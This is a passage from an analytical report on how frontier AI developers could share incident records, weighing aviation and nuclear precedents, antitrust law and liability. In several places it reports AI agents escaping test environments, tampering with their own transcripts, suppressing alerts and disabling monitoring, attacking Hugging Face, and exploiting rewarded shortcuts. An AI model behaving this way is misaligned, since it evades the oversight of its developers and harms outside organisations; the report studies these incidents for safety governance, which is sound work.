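Airlines that fly the same type of aircraft can apply each other's findings directly. Frontier AI developers each build their own models, so a finding about one developer's model may not hold for another's. Findings about shared contractors, test software or training methods would transfer more easily.

Regulations also require airliners to carry recorders that log a specified set of measurements. AI developers choose what to log and how long to keep it. In the July attack, some agents tampered with their own transcripts. If a crash raises doubts about an airline's account, the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate without the airline's consent. There is no equivalent investigator for AI, despite calls to create one.

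The small number of developers is a more basic problem. Suppose a pool has six members and one submits this record: "During a hacking test on a contractor's servers, our agent escaped after 30 hours. We released the model two weeks later." The pool removes the company's name and the word "our", then sends the record to the other five. A recipient can rule itself out, which leaves five candidates. It knows two of them run all their hacking tests in-house, so three remain. Only two of those let agents run for more than a day, and only one of the two released a model that month, so the recipient can identify the company.

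The pool could leave out the release date and replace "30 hours" with "more than a day", which would leave two candidates. If it also removed the contractor's name and the length of the test, recipients would learn only that an agent had escaped from a hacking test. They would not know which contractor to call or which of their own tests to check.

Incident records are harder to anonymise for AI developers than for airlines, partly because there are fewer developers. If each detail in a record rules out half the candidates, a reader needs about three details to identify one of five developers, but about six to identify one of 46 rival airlines. A record about a common type of jet at a busy airport could also describe thousands of flights. AI transcripts are harder still to disguise, because engineers who know a rival's model well may recognise its writing style.

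An average can also reveal a company's own rate. Suppose six developers pool a million test runs. One contributes 900,000 of them, and its agents escape 5 times in every 10,000 runs. Agents at the other five escape once in every 10,000. The pooled rate is 4.6 per 10,000, close to the large developer's own rate. Averaging the six companies' rates with equal weight gives about 1.7 and hides the large developer's rate better. But if only two companies contribute, each can use its own rate to work out the other's exactly. A pool should therefore publish an average only when several companies have contributed.

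Removing names is still worthwhile for warnings sent to thousands of outsiders, most of whom know little about how each developer runs its tests. Among the developers, it is safer to assume that everyone will work out the source and to limit what they may do with the information.

### Inspection by peers in the nuclear industry

Nuclear operators in the United States already share on this basis. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was at low power and they corrected the mistake in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged his company to warn its other customers, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania plant with a similar reactor that belonged to a different utility. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open there too, the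 operators made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Every company that operates a US nuclear power plant belongs to it. INPO collects reports of problems, works out which ones matter to other plants and sends out the lessons. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants visits each plant to watch the operators at work, interview staff and look for weaknesses. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

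The plant's managers receive the full findings, and chief executives learn how their plants compare at a private annual meeting. INPO does not publish its ratings or reports, but an executive whose plant is rated poorly has to face the other executives, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

This pressure can be slow to work. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut it down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's directors that management was at fault, and senior executives soon left. Peer inspection can also miss serious faults. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. INPO's teams and federal inspectors had both missed the damage as it built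 up over several years. Because INPO's reports are confidential, outsiders could not have noticed what the inspections had missed.

Nuclear operators had good reason to accept inspection by their peers, because they feared that another serious accident at any plant could close all of them. In 1979 most utilities also had regional monopolies, so a visitor from another plant was not trying to win their customers. AI developers share some of this fear, since an incident at one company could bring restrictions for all. But they compete directly, and a visiting engineer from a rival could learn a great deal from an unreleased model or a training method.

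Developers could reduce this risk by limiting inspections to test environments, logging and incident response. Most inspectors could work for an independent body, and a few could be employees of rival developers who agree to stay out of product decisions for a time. METR and Redwood's visit to OpenAI showed that a developer can let outsiders read sensitive records, although no rival took part.

### What developers could copy now

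AI developers could adopt much of this by contract, within competition law's limits on exchanges between rivals, but other parts depend on powers that only lawmakers can grant.

| Feature | What developers could agree on now | What would need law |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral holder | Hire an independent body to store records and carry out agreed studies | Protection from public release once a government agency has the records |
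| Limits on use | Promise not to use one another's records in marketing or product work | A ban on penalties based on shared records |
| Comparison with a pooled rate | Define an escape and report the number of runs | None for voluntary comparisons |
| Standard records | Adopt a common log format that agents cannot alter | A minimum record that every developer must keep |
| Peer inspection | Invite a joint team to examine tests and incident response | Power to inspect a company that refuses |
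| Staff reports | Let employees contact the neutral holder despite confidentiality agreements | Protection from dismissal, and a waiver of any official penalties |

The penalty waiver that pilots receive would have little value in AI today, because no federal regulator can suspend a developer's licence for an escaped agent. A waiver encourages reporting only when a company or employee would otherwise face a penalty. If Congress created penalties, the same law could waive them for companies that promptly report honest mistakes.

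Developers would do well to start by agreeing on common definitions. This doesn't require anyone to hand over a transcript, and developers could test the definitions on old runs before they exchange any figures. Legal protection is likely to take much longer. The FAA spent about ten years on talks and rule-making with airlines and pilot unions before it issued its guidance on flight recordings in 2004, and ASIAS began three years later. By then many airlines had spent years collecting and studying their own data, so they had data to pool when the protections were ready.

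## Competition: the incentive to withhold and antitrust law

A developer that tells its rivals about an incident helps them avoid the same mistake, but bears most of the harm from disclosing it. Antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, is another reason for caution. In September 2026 Anthropic asked for a limited waiver so that developers could cooperate on safety, while OpenAI said developers did not need one. When the incident is a company's own failure, the commercial incentive to withhold it is probably the bigger obstacle, because that incentive would remain even if Congress granted an exemption.

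### Why withholding pays

Suppose two developers have each had an incident that the other could learn from. A developer that shares its incident loses 2 units, in staff time and reputation, and its rival gains 4 from avoided accidents. The units are arbitrary.

| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Company shares | 2 each | Company −2, rival 4 |
| Company withholds | Company 4, rival −2 | 0 each |

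If the rival shares, the company gets 4 by withholding and 2 by sharing. If the rival withholds, the company gets 0 by withholding and loses 2 by sharing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because withholding is better for each company in both cases, so both withhold and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had shared.

The result changes if a company benefits from its rival's safety. As in the nuclear industry, an accident at one company could lead to restrictions on all of them. If such restrictions would cost the company 50, and sharing makes them 5 percentage points less likely, sharing is worth 2.5 to the company whatever the rival does, which is more than the cost of 2.

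Owning part of a rival has a similar but weaker effect. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI. If Microsoft shared something worth 4 to OpenAI, its stake would gain about 1.1. That would cut its net loss from 2 to about 0.9, so Microsoft would still do better by withholding.

### Repeated dealing and share-to-receive rules

Companies that expect to deal with each other again can punish withholding. Suppose each shares until the other withholds, then stops permanently. A company that always shares gets 2 each round, while one that withholds gets 4 once and nothing afterwards. If the chance of another round is always d, the expected total from sharing is 2/(1 − d). This is at least 4 when d is at least 50%, so companies can do better by sharing if the relationship is likely to last.

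The calculation assumes that the rival always notices withholding, but a company that hides an incident looks the same as one that had none. If the rival discovers a hidden incident with probability q, sharing is worthwhile only when d is at least 1/(1 + q). With a one-in-four chance of discovery, the required chance of another round rises from 50% to 80%. A developer that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead will also care less about future rounds, however likely they are.

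A share-to-receive rule can work even in a single round. Both companies send their accounts to a neutral body, which releases them only if it has received both. A company that withholds gets 0 instead of 4. If it shares and its rival doesn't, the body returns the account unread, and the company loses only the cost of preparing it, say 0.5. Sharing is therefore the better choice if the company thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to share too.

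Members can satisfy such a rule with their least embarrassing material. A developer might contribute a jailbreak every month and never mention that its agents had escaped from a test. To prevent this, the pool could ask every member the same questions each quarter, such as how many test runs it carried out and how many involved an agent exceeding its limits. A company that wanted to hide an incident would then have to give a false written answer, which is riskier than staying silent. The pool should still send urgent warnings to everyone, since excluding a company could harm its customers and other people.

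### What economic models of security sharing found

Economic models of computer security differ on how sharing information affects a company's own security efforts. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn found that firms that share information spend less on security, because each can rely partly on what the others have learned. Their security may rise or fall as a result. In a hypothetical case, a firm that would spend 100 alone might spend 80 and receive information worth another 25, which would leave it better protected. If it spent only 70 and received the same information, it would be worse protected.

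Even in that case, sharing lets a firm reach its original level of security at a lower cost. But the three researchers also found that, without suitable incentives, each firm would try to use the others' information while withholding its own. Firms would then invest too little in security. This supports share-to-receive rules, because firms that had only agreed to share would still be tempted to withhold.

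Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more optimistic conclusion in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, firms compete for customers, and better security increases demand for their products. Sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other. They also found that sharing is worth more when the firms' products are close substitutes, and that larger firms benefit more from it.

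Their result seems to apply to frontier developers, which are large and sell similar products. But it depends on customers rewarding security, and customers can't easily tell which developer's agents are least likely to stray from their task. A control incident may also damage a company's reputation more than an attack by criminals would, because the company's own product caused the incident. Both papers are theoretical and concern ordinary computer security, so they help explain the incentives but don't show how much AI developers would share.

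### How US antitrust law treats cooperation

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. It applies only when separate parties act together. A developer may therefore delay its own model without violating Section 1, but two developers that agree to delay theirs risk violating it. Almost any contract restrains someone's trade, so the courts read the law as banning only unreasonable restraints.

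Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal without examining their effects, including agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. Lawyers call such an agreement "naked" if it is unconnected to any legitimate collaboration (Mondaq, *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry*). If companies need a restriction for a genuine joint project, courts usually examine it more fully, under the rule of reason.

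Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must first show harm to competition, which usually requires showing that the companies have market power. The companies can respond that their cooperation benefits competition, for example by producing a better product. The plaintiff can then argue that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way. If a real benefit remains, the court weighs it against the harm. According to Reason's *A New Bipartisan Bill Promises Innovation and Choice. It Will Deliver Neither* (2026), the plaintiff must finally show that the net harm outweighs the justifications.

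Safety does not excuse every restriction on competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned engineers from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was bad. The same objection would apply if developers agreed to release fewer models on the grounds that competition makes them careless, but not if they exchanged jailbreaks, since the exchange makes their products safer without limiting what anyone sells.

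### When exchanging information is the offence

Companies can break Section 1 without agreeing to raise prices or reduce output. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes had told one another, on request, what they were charging particular customers. They remained free to set their own prices, but the Supreme Court found that the exchange had stabilised prices and was unlawful. In a 1978 case about plasterboard, the Court explained that such exchanges are not automatically illegal, and that their legality depends partly on the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged.

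Exchanging information is riskier for competition in frontier AI because so few developers compete. If one of three leading developers privately tells the other two that its next model will be late, both may decide to compete less hard. In a market of a hundred bakeries, one could tell another about its plans and the rest would still compete.

A neutral intermediary reduces the risk but does not remove it. In 2023 the Department of Justice (DOJ) sued Agri Stats, which collects detailed data from meat processors and sells them reports comparing their results. The DOJ alleged that the reports helped the processors limit competition. *DOJ-Agri Stats Settlement Offers Key Benchmarking Lessons* (Katerberg and Ortega Alvarez, 2026) reports that the two sides settled on September 12, 2026. A pool that compares developers' escape rates would also collect competitors' data and return comparisons,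 so its lawyers would want to study the settlement.

Older federal guidance for healthcare, which the agencies withdrew in 2023, offers a cautious template. It protected surveys of prices and costs if a third party ran them, the data was more than three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five providers, with none accounting for more than 25% of it. The earlier example, in which one developer contributed 900,000 of a million test runs, would exceed the 25% limit. That would not make the comparison illegal, because escape rates are not prices, but following the same limits would also make it harder to work out one company's rate.

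### Four items sorted by risk

Competitively sensitive information is information that can reduce competition if rivals exchange it. Incident records often contain some, and the risk depends on what a rival could do with it.

| Item | What a rival learns about safety | What it learns about competition | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack sample, such as a working jailbreak | Which requests to block | Almost nothing | Low |
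| Root-cause analysis | Why a safeguard failed or an agent left its task | Possibly training methods or a future model's design | Low if limited to the failure |
| Training plan | Usually little | How much the company will invest, and when | High |
| Release date | Usually little | How long it can wait before it has to compete | Highest |

*AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law firm analysis on Mondaq, supports most of this order. It compares sharing threat indicators, model vulnerabilities and incident reports to ordinary cybersecurity sharing, and places sharing information about training investment and release timing closer to an antitrust violation. A root-cause analysis could fall into either category, depending on what it includes.

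A hypothetical incident analysis might read: "During the March training run, we rewarded the model for unintended shortcuts. We will repeat the run in October with twice as many chips and release the model in January." The first sentence could help every developer check its own training. The second contains a training plan and a release date, which the company could delete without making the lesson less useful. A sentence such as "removing the faulty rewards will delay us by two months" is harder to edit because it combines the remedy, which rivals need to know about, with its commercial effect, which they don't.

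Companies sometimes have a safety reason to agree on a date. If a jailbreak works on three companies' models, they may want to keep it secret until all three have fixed it. Security researchers routinely arrange this kind of delay for software flaws. Agreeing when to publish a jailbreak carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing when to release a model, but the companies should limit the agreement to what the fix requires. They can also send engineers who have no role in pricing or product planning to the discussions, and each decide alone how to respond.

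### What the agencies have said

In April 2014 the DOJ and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust agencies, issued a joint statement on sharing cybersecurity information. According to Mondaq, they considered properly designed exchanges unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They were referring to exchanges of technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output, customers or strategic plans. The statement does not depend on the 2015 Act, so a lapse in that law would not end it.

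The statement is a good guide to sharing jailbreaks and other attack samples. Like the 2015 Act, it is less helpful for sharing an account of how training went wrong. It also doesn't bind the courts. States and private parties can bring their own cases, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

Companies had broader guidance until December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines dated from 2000 and included safety zones, within which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration. The general zone covered companies with a combined market share of up to 20%. The leading AI developers together would probably have exceeded this, so losing the safety zones mattered less to them than losing the explanation of how the agencies judge exchanges of information.

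In February 2026 the DOJ and FTC opened a joint inquiry into replacement guidelines, and comments closed in May. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and there is no sign that they had issued it by December. AI Central reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has criticised the withdrawal of the earlier guidelines for having "left millions of businesses in the dark".

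Developers can still ask the DOJ about a particular plan through its business review procedure. A company describes what it wants to do, and the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. A favourable answer does not rule out later enforcement or private lawsuits. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the DOJ aimed to answer urgent requests within seven days. In September, Stanley Woodward, who heads the DOJ's antitrust work, promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. The Frontier Model Forum could submit a sample root-cause analysis for review, and would learn more that way than by asking whether "safety cooperation" is legal.

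### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. Companies can defend a restriction if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A separate EU regulation exempts some joint research between competitors, generally only if their combined market share is 25% or less.

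A single private message can create an antitrust problem. European authorities presume that a company that receives a rival's plans and keeps competing in the same market takes those plans into account. If an incident report contains a rival's release date, the recipient should therefore object in writing and keep the date from its product staff.

Private damages claims can far exceed the official fine. In 2020 the European Commission fined buyers of ethylene, a chemical used in plastics, €260 million for coordinating their price negotiations. Mondaq reports that sellers' claims for damages had passed €10 billion by mid-2026, almost 40 times the fine. Coordinating on price is much more serious than exchanging incident records, but these figures help explain why lawyers ask what other information a document contains.

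### The case for an exemption

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) makes the fullest case for changing the rules. It argues that developers competing to build the most powerful models may neglect safety, and that cooperation could prevent this. The possibility of an antitrust case may deter developers from cooperating, even if they would win. Felstead proposes that the government consider safe harbors modelled on existing laws for information sharing and joint research, and clearer guidance from the agencies.

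The paper lists incident and near-miss sharing as one of several forms of cooperation, along with joint testing, shared computing power and agreements to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold. These carry very different antitrust risks, since a pause directly restricts output and an incident report need not. Felstead also cites a 2025 pilot in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models. It shows that two close competitors could work together on safety without a new antitrust exemption, although it does not show what they left out for legal reasons.

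The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some protection from antitrust liability. Companies that register a venture can limit private damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount, and courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason. Developers might use the Act for joint research into why agents leave their tasks. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls the protection partial, and the Act would be a poor fit for an agreement meant mainly to slow development.

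### The claim against Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, a security arrangement in which selected companies use Anthropic's Mythos model to find and repair software flaws, has attracted antitrust criticism. It has more than 40 members, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and CrowdStrike, and some of them compete. Madhavi Singh argued in the competition-policy publication ProMarket that the group could break Section 1 in two ways.

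Singh's first concern is that members exchange technical data and best practices, which could lead them to act alike. Her second is that excluded companies must wait for a tool their rivals already have. A browser maker outside the group, for example, would have to leave flaws in its product that Google can find and fix in its own. Singh suggests that a court might treat the exclusion as a collective refusal to deal, which can be automatically illegal.

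The exclusion argument would be strong if the members had agreed to keep their competitors out, but much weaker if Anthropic chose its own partners, since a supplier is generally free to decide whom it deals with. Sharing information about software flaws is also close to what the agencies approved in 2014. The greater concerns are that members could use Mythos to improve their commercial products, or that their shared practices could become standards that smaller companies can't meet. Singh recommends a business review to set limits on both, and says it could also examine how long the members keep their exclusive access.

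### The dispute over a waiver

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on September 12, 2026, calling on developers to slow the pace of frontier AI. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told reporters that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. He cited the airlines as a precedent, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Business Today reports that Lehane also revealed that Anthropic had proposed a limited government waiver.

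Accounts differ on what the companies wanted. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for safety measures. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, describes AI companies seeking a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The difference matters because current law could allow developers to discuss incidents, as Lehane says, and still make it legally risky for them to agree on how fast to build models, as Amodei says.

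Officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use both to keep competitors out. His predecessor Lina Khan noted that there is no AI exemption from existing laws. Jonathan Kanter, who led the DOJ's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

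Smaller competitors also object. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails, but questioned who would write them and whose interests they would protect. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Cohere later joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral in signing an international declaration promising early warnings and some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta have not signed and that enforcement is unclear.

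In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that reduce competition. Another argued that the agencies lack the expertise to weigh competition against safety and that the engineers' case may forbid them to. These are good objections to protecting a joint slowdown, but they apply much less to protecting an exchange of incident records that leaves every company free to act as it chooses.

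Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a bill that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. It could therefore protect accounts of loss-of-control incidents that may fall outside the 2015 Act. Claims Journal cites an unnamed source who said that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, also reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year. It is uncertain whether the exemption, or the defence bill itself, will become law.

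Such a law would help companies that already want to share, but a share-to-receive rule would still be necessary for those that don't. If legal risk accounted for 0.5 of the cost of 2 in the sharing game, an exemption would lower the cost to 1.5, but a company would still do better by withholding in a single round. With repeated dealing and perfect detection, the chance of another round needed to sustain sharing would fall from 50% to 37.5%.

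### The planned standards body

The cooperation Lehane described includes a standards body that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are planning. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded organisation to test powerful models before release. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay appeared. On September 15 OpenAI confirmed the work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

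The most detailed account of the plan is 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article that relays later reporting by The Information. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would support outside testing of models before release, accredit auditors and specify how companies should carry out their earlier safety promises. It would also write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.

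There is no reliable confirmation that SAFA had been founded by December 2026. A news aggregator has reported a launch, but none of the three companies appears to have announced one. In late September the organisers were still discussing candidates for chief executive and chair, some of whom they had not yet approached. They had also not decided who could join or whether SAFA would run its own tests.

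The reported plan would therefore give SAFA a limited role in incidents. Rules could make the companies' incident counts comparable, for instance by requiring all of them to count failed escapes. But SAFA would not necessarily receive the reports, match records across companies or tell one developer what happened at another. It would need analysts and secure access to records to do that, and neither is among its reported functions.

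SAFA would also need to avoid favouring its founders. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving a rival plastic product. The proposal lost by four votes. The Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against Allied Tube, one of the steel companies, despite its argument that it had only tried to influence a safety code. SAFA could create a similar problem if its founders wrote incident rules that only large companies could afford to follow. 李 reports that some people in the industry already fear SAFA could shut out developers of open models.

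FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, has two legal advantages that SAFA would lack unless Congress provided them. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and approves its rules, which gives FINRA considerable protection from antitrust claims. Federal law also requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. Without such a requirement, a developer that disliked SAFA's incident rules could leave.

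## Liability: how shared findings can be used against the company

An antitrust exemption would let a developer tell its rivals why its agent escaped, but anyone the agent had harmed could still use that account against the developer in court. A useful incident analysis explains what went wrong, who knew about the danger and which safeguard would have prevented the incident, and a plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove much the same things. Lawyers therefore have good reason to advise a company to limit what it writes down about an incident, and especially what it shares.

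### How an analysis reaches a court

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Suppose an AI agent escapes its test environment and damages a hospital's records. The developer's engineers write an account of the incident, noting that a colleague had reported the open network route two weeks earlier. If the hospital sues and asks for all documents about the escape, the developer has to hand over the account unless a legal privilege applies. The hearsay rule, which keeps many out-of-court statements from a jury, would not help the developer, because courts allow a party's own statements to be used against it.

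The hospital can also demand the account from anyone else who has a copy, such as a rival developer or the operator of a pool. State attorneys general and the FTC can demand documents during an investigation, before deciding whether to sue.

Investors can also bring claims. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data. Staff wrote a memo warning that disclosure would probably attract regulators, and the company did not disclose the flaw. Its parent, Alphabet, then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw and the memo that October, and shareholders sued. A federal appeals court revived much of their case in 2021, citing the memo as a sign that executives had known, and Alphabet settled in 2024 for $350 million. The claim depended on the difference between what Google wrote internally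 and what Alphabet told the public, so a candid analysis is most dangerous to a company whose public statements are more favourable than its private ones.

Courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a company's later repair as proof of negligence, since that would discourage repairs. But this protection usually covers only the repair, not the investigation that led to it.

### The Capital One ruling

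Companies mainly rely on two doctrines to keep an analysis out of court. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a company and its lawyers that are made to seek or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers documents that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. A 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One shows how easily an incident report can fall outside the work-product doctrine.

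In March 2019 a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans who held or had applied for Capital One credit cards. The bank already had a contract with the security company Mandiant for help with incidents. After the bank discovered the theft in July, its law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for much the same work, except that Mandiant would now take direction from the lawyers and report to them. The bank first paid Mandiant from an existing retainer, which it had classified as a business expense, not a legal one. Mandiant's report went to the bank's directors, about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm.

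After a hacker broke into Capital One's systems, customers sued and asked for the bank's report on the breach. In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order a month later. The main question was whether the bank would have commissioned a similar report if it had not expected a lawsuit. The judges thought it would have, because it needed to know how the hacker got in. The long list of recipients also suggested that the bank had used the report for ordinary business. Capital One later settled the customers' claims for $190 million.

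The same reasoning would apply to most AI incident analyses. A developer needs to know why its agents left a test even if nobody sues, and the engineers who can fix the problem have to read the analysis. This internal usefulness weakens the claim that the document was written for a lawsuit.

Some companies run two investigations, one for the business and another for the lawyers. The retailer Target did this after a theft of customers' card data in 2013, and a court largely protected the lawyers' version from disclosure. In 2021 a court in Washington rejected a similar claim by the law firm Clark Hill, because only one of its supposed two investigations had produced a real report, and the firm had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI. Even if the method works, it suits incident sharing poorly, because the lawyers end up with the fullest account while the engineers, who would do the sharing,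 get a thinner one.

### Sending the analysis to a rival

A company usually loses attorney-client privilege over a document when it shows the document to an outsider. Work-product protection, by contrast, generally survives unless the company gives the document to its opponent or makes it much easier for the opponent to obtain. A rival developer is not the opponent in the hospital's lawsuit, so sharing under a strict confidentiality agreement might preserve this protection. But the Capital One ruling suggests that an engineering analysis may have no work-product protection to preserve.

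Parties with the same legal problem can sometimes share privileged documents under the common-interest doctrine. Two developers that a hospital has sued over the same test contractor could probably use it, but two that simply want safer agents probably could not, because their common interest is technical. New York's highest court limited the doctrine in 2016 to parties involved in a lawsuit or reasonably expecting one. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 preserves privilege when a company gives threat indicators to the federal government, but has no matching clause for giving them to a competitor.

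In an invented example, a developer faces a 20% chance of being sued for $100 million. A plaintiff with the developer's logs and an expert witness would win half the time, and one who also had the developer's own analysis would win 70% of the time. If the plaintiff is certain to obtain the analysis, writing it adds $4 million to the developer's expected liability (a 20% chance of a suit × a 20-point higher chance of losing × $100 million). If the analysis stays with the lawyers and there is a one-in-four chance that a court orders its release, it adds $1 million. Sharing the analysis could therefore add up to $3 million more, and most of the safety benefit would go to competitors.

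The recipient takes on some risk too. A company that reads a rival's warning about impossible test tasks, changes nothing and then has a similar escape can hardly claim that the escape was unforeseeable. The 2015 Act specifies that it does not create a duty to act on an indicator a company receives, but a root-cause analysis may not count as an indicator. A cautious lawyer might advise the company not to join the pool, or to join only if it has the staff to deal with every warning.

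### What California took from OpenAI's disclosures

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and by letting agents into other organisations' systems. He also claims that the testing created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. No court has ruled on either claim.

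The best-known number in the case comes from OpenAI. As NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports, the state says the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had made public and more than outside researchers had found. Several other allegations also have a source in what OpenAI or its invited reviewers disclosed:

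| Allegation | Origin of the information |
|---|---|
| OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times | OpenAI's statement to the attorney general's office |
| Agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | A report OpenAI published in early October |
| More capable models are harder to supervise | Research OpenAI published about a month later |
| About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Same figure as in the METR and Redwood review, which OpenAI allowed |
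| OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | Consistent with OpenAI's own August account of the June 27 alert |
| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | The state's dealings with the company |

The Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions the October and November publications. The state seems to have built much of its case from material that OpenAI released voluntarily or supplied when asked. It also had other sources, since Hugging Face had published its own account and outside researchers had found further incidents.

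Even a general statement of concern can help an opponent. After the attack, OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents could bypass technical controls without proper safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports this statement alongside Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The state can present OpenAI's warning about future agents as an admission that the July safeguards were inadequate.

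The figure of 80 also took on a different meaning in the case. IBTimes UK points out that these were cases OpenAI had reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office nevertheless called the attack on Hugging Face "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). An agent can exceed its limits without attacking anyone's computer, so a developer that records every minor breach, as a good incident pool would require, risks looking worse than one that records only break-ins.

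The fines would be modest if a court counted each incident once. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, so 80 violations would cost $400,000. But courts can also count each misleading statement as a violation, which is how California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson in 2022 in a case about surgical mesh. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. In addition, it is seeking a court order that would change how the company tests its models, which could matter more to a frontier developer than any fine.

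The case also covers what OpenAI allegedly withheld. Bonta complains that the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies that it stonewalled. It cites its technical report and the outside review as evidence of good faith, and says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major developer has found. This argument has some merit, since the state would have had less to quote if OpenAI had written less. But withholding information gives a regulator a different complaint, and may leave a company with no evidence to show a judge that it took the problem seriously.

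The case could also reveal more than any voluntary arrangement has so far. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that discovery might produce a fuller account of what happened. Competitors could learn from whatever becomes public, which might include how training produced the behaviour, a question the outside reviewers were not allowed to examine. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling before trial. It would also take a long time, and OpenAI could ask the judge to seal documents containing trade secrets.

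### The FTC probe and other investigations

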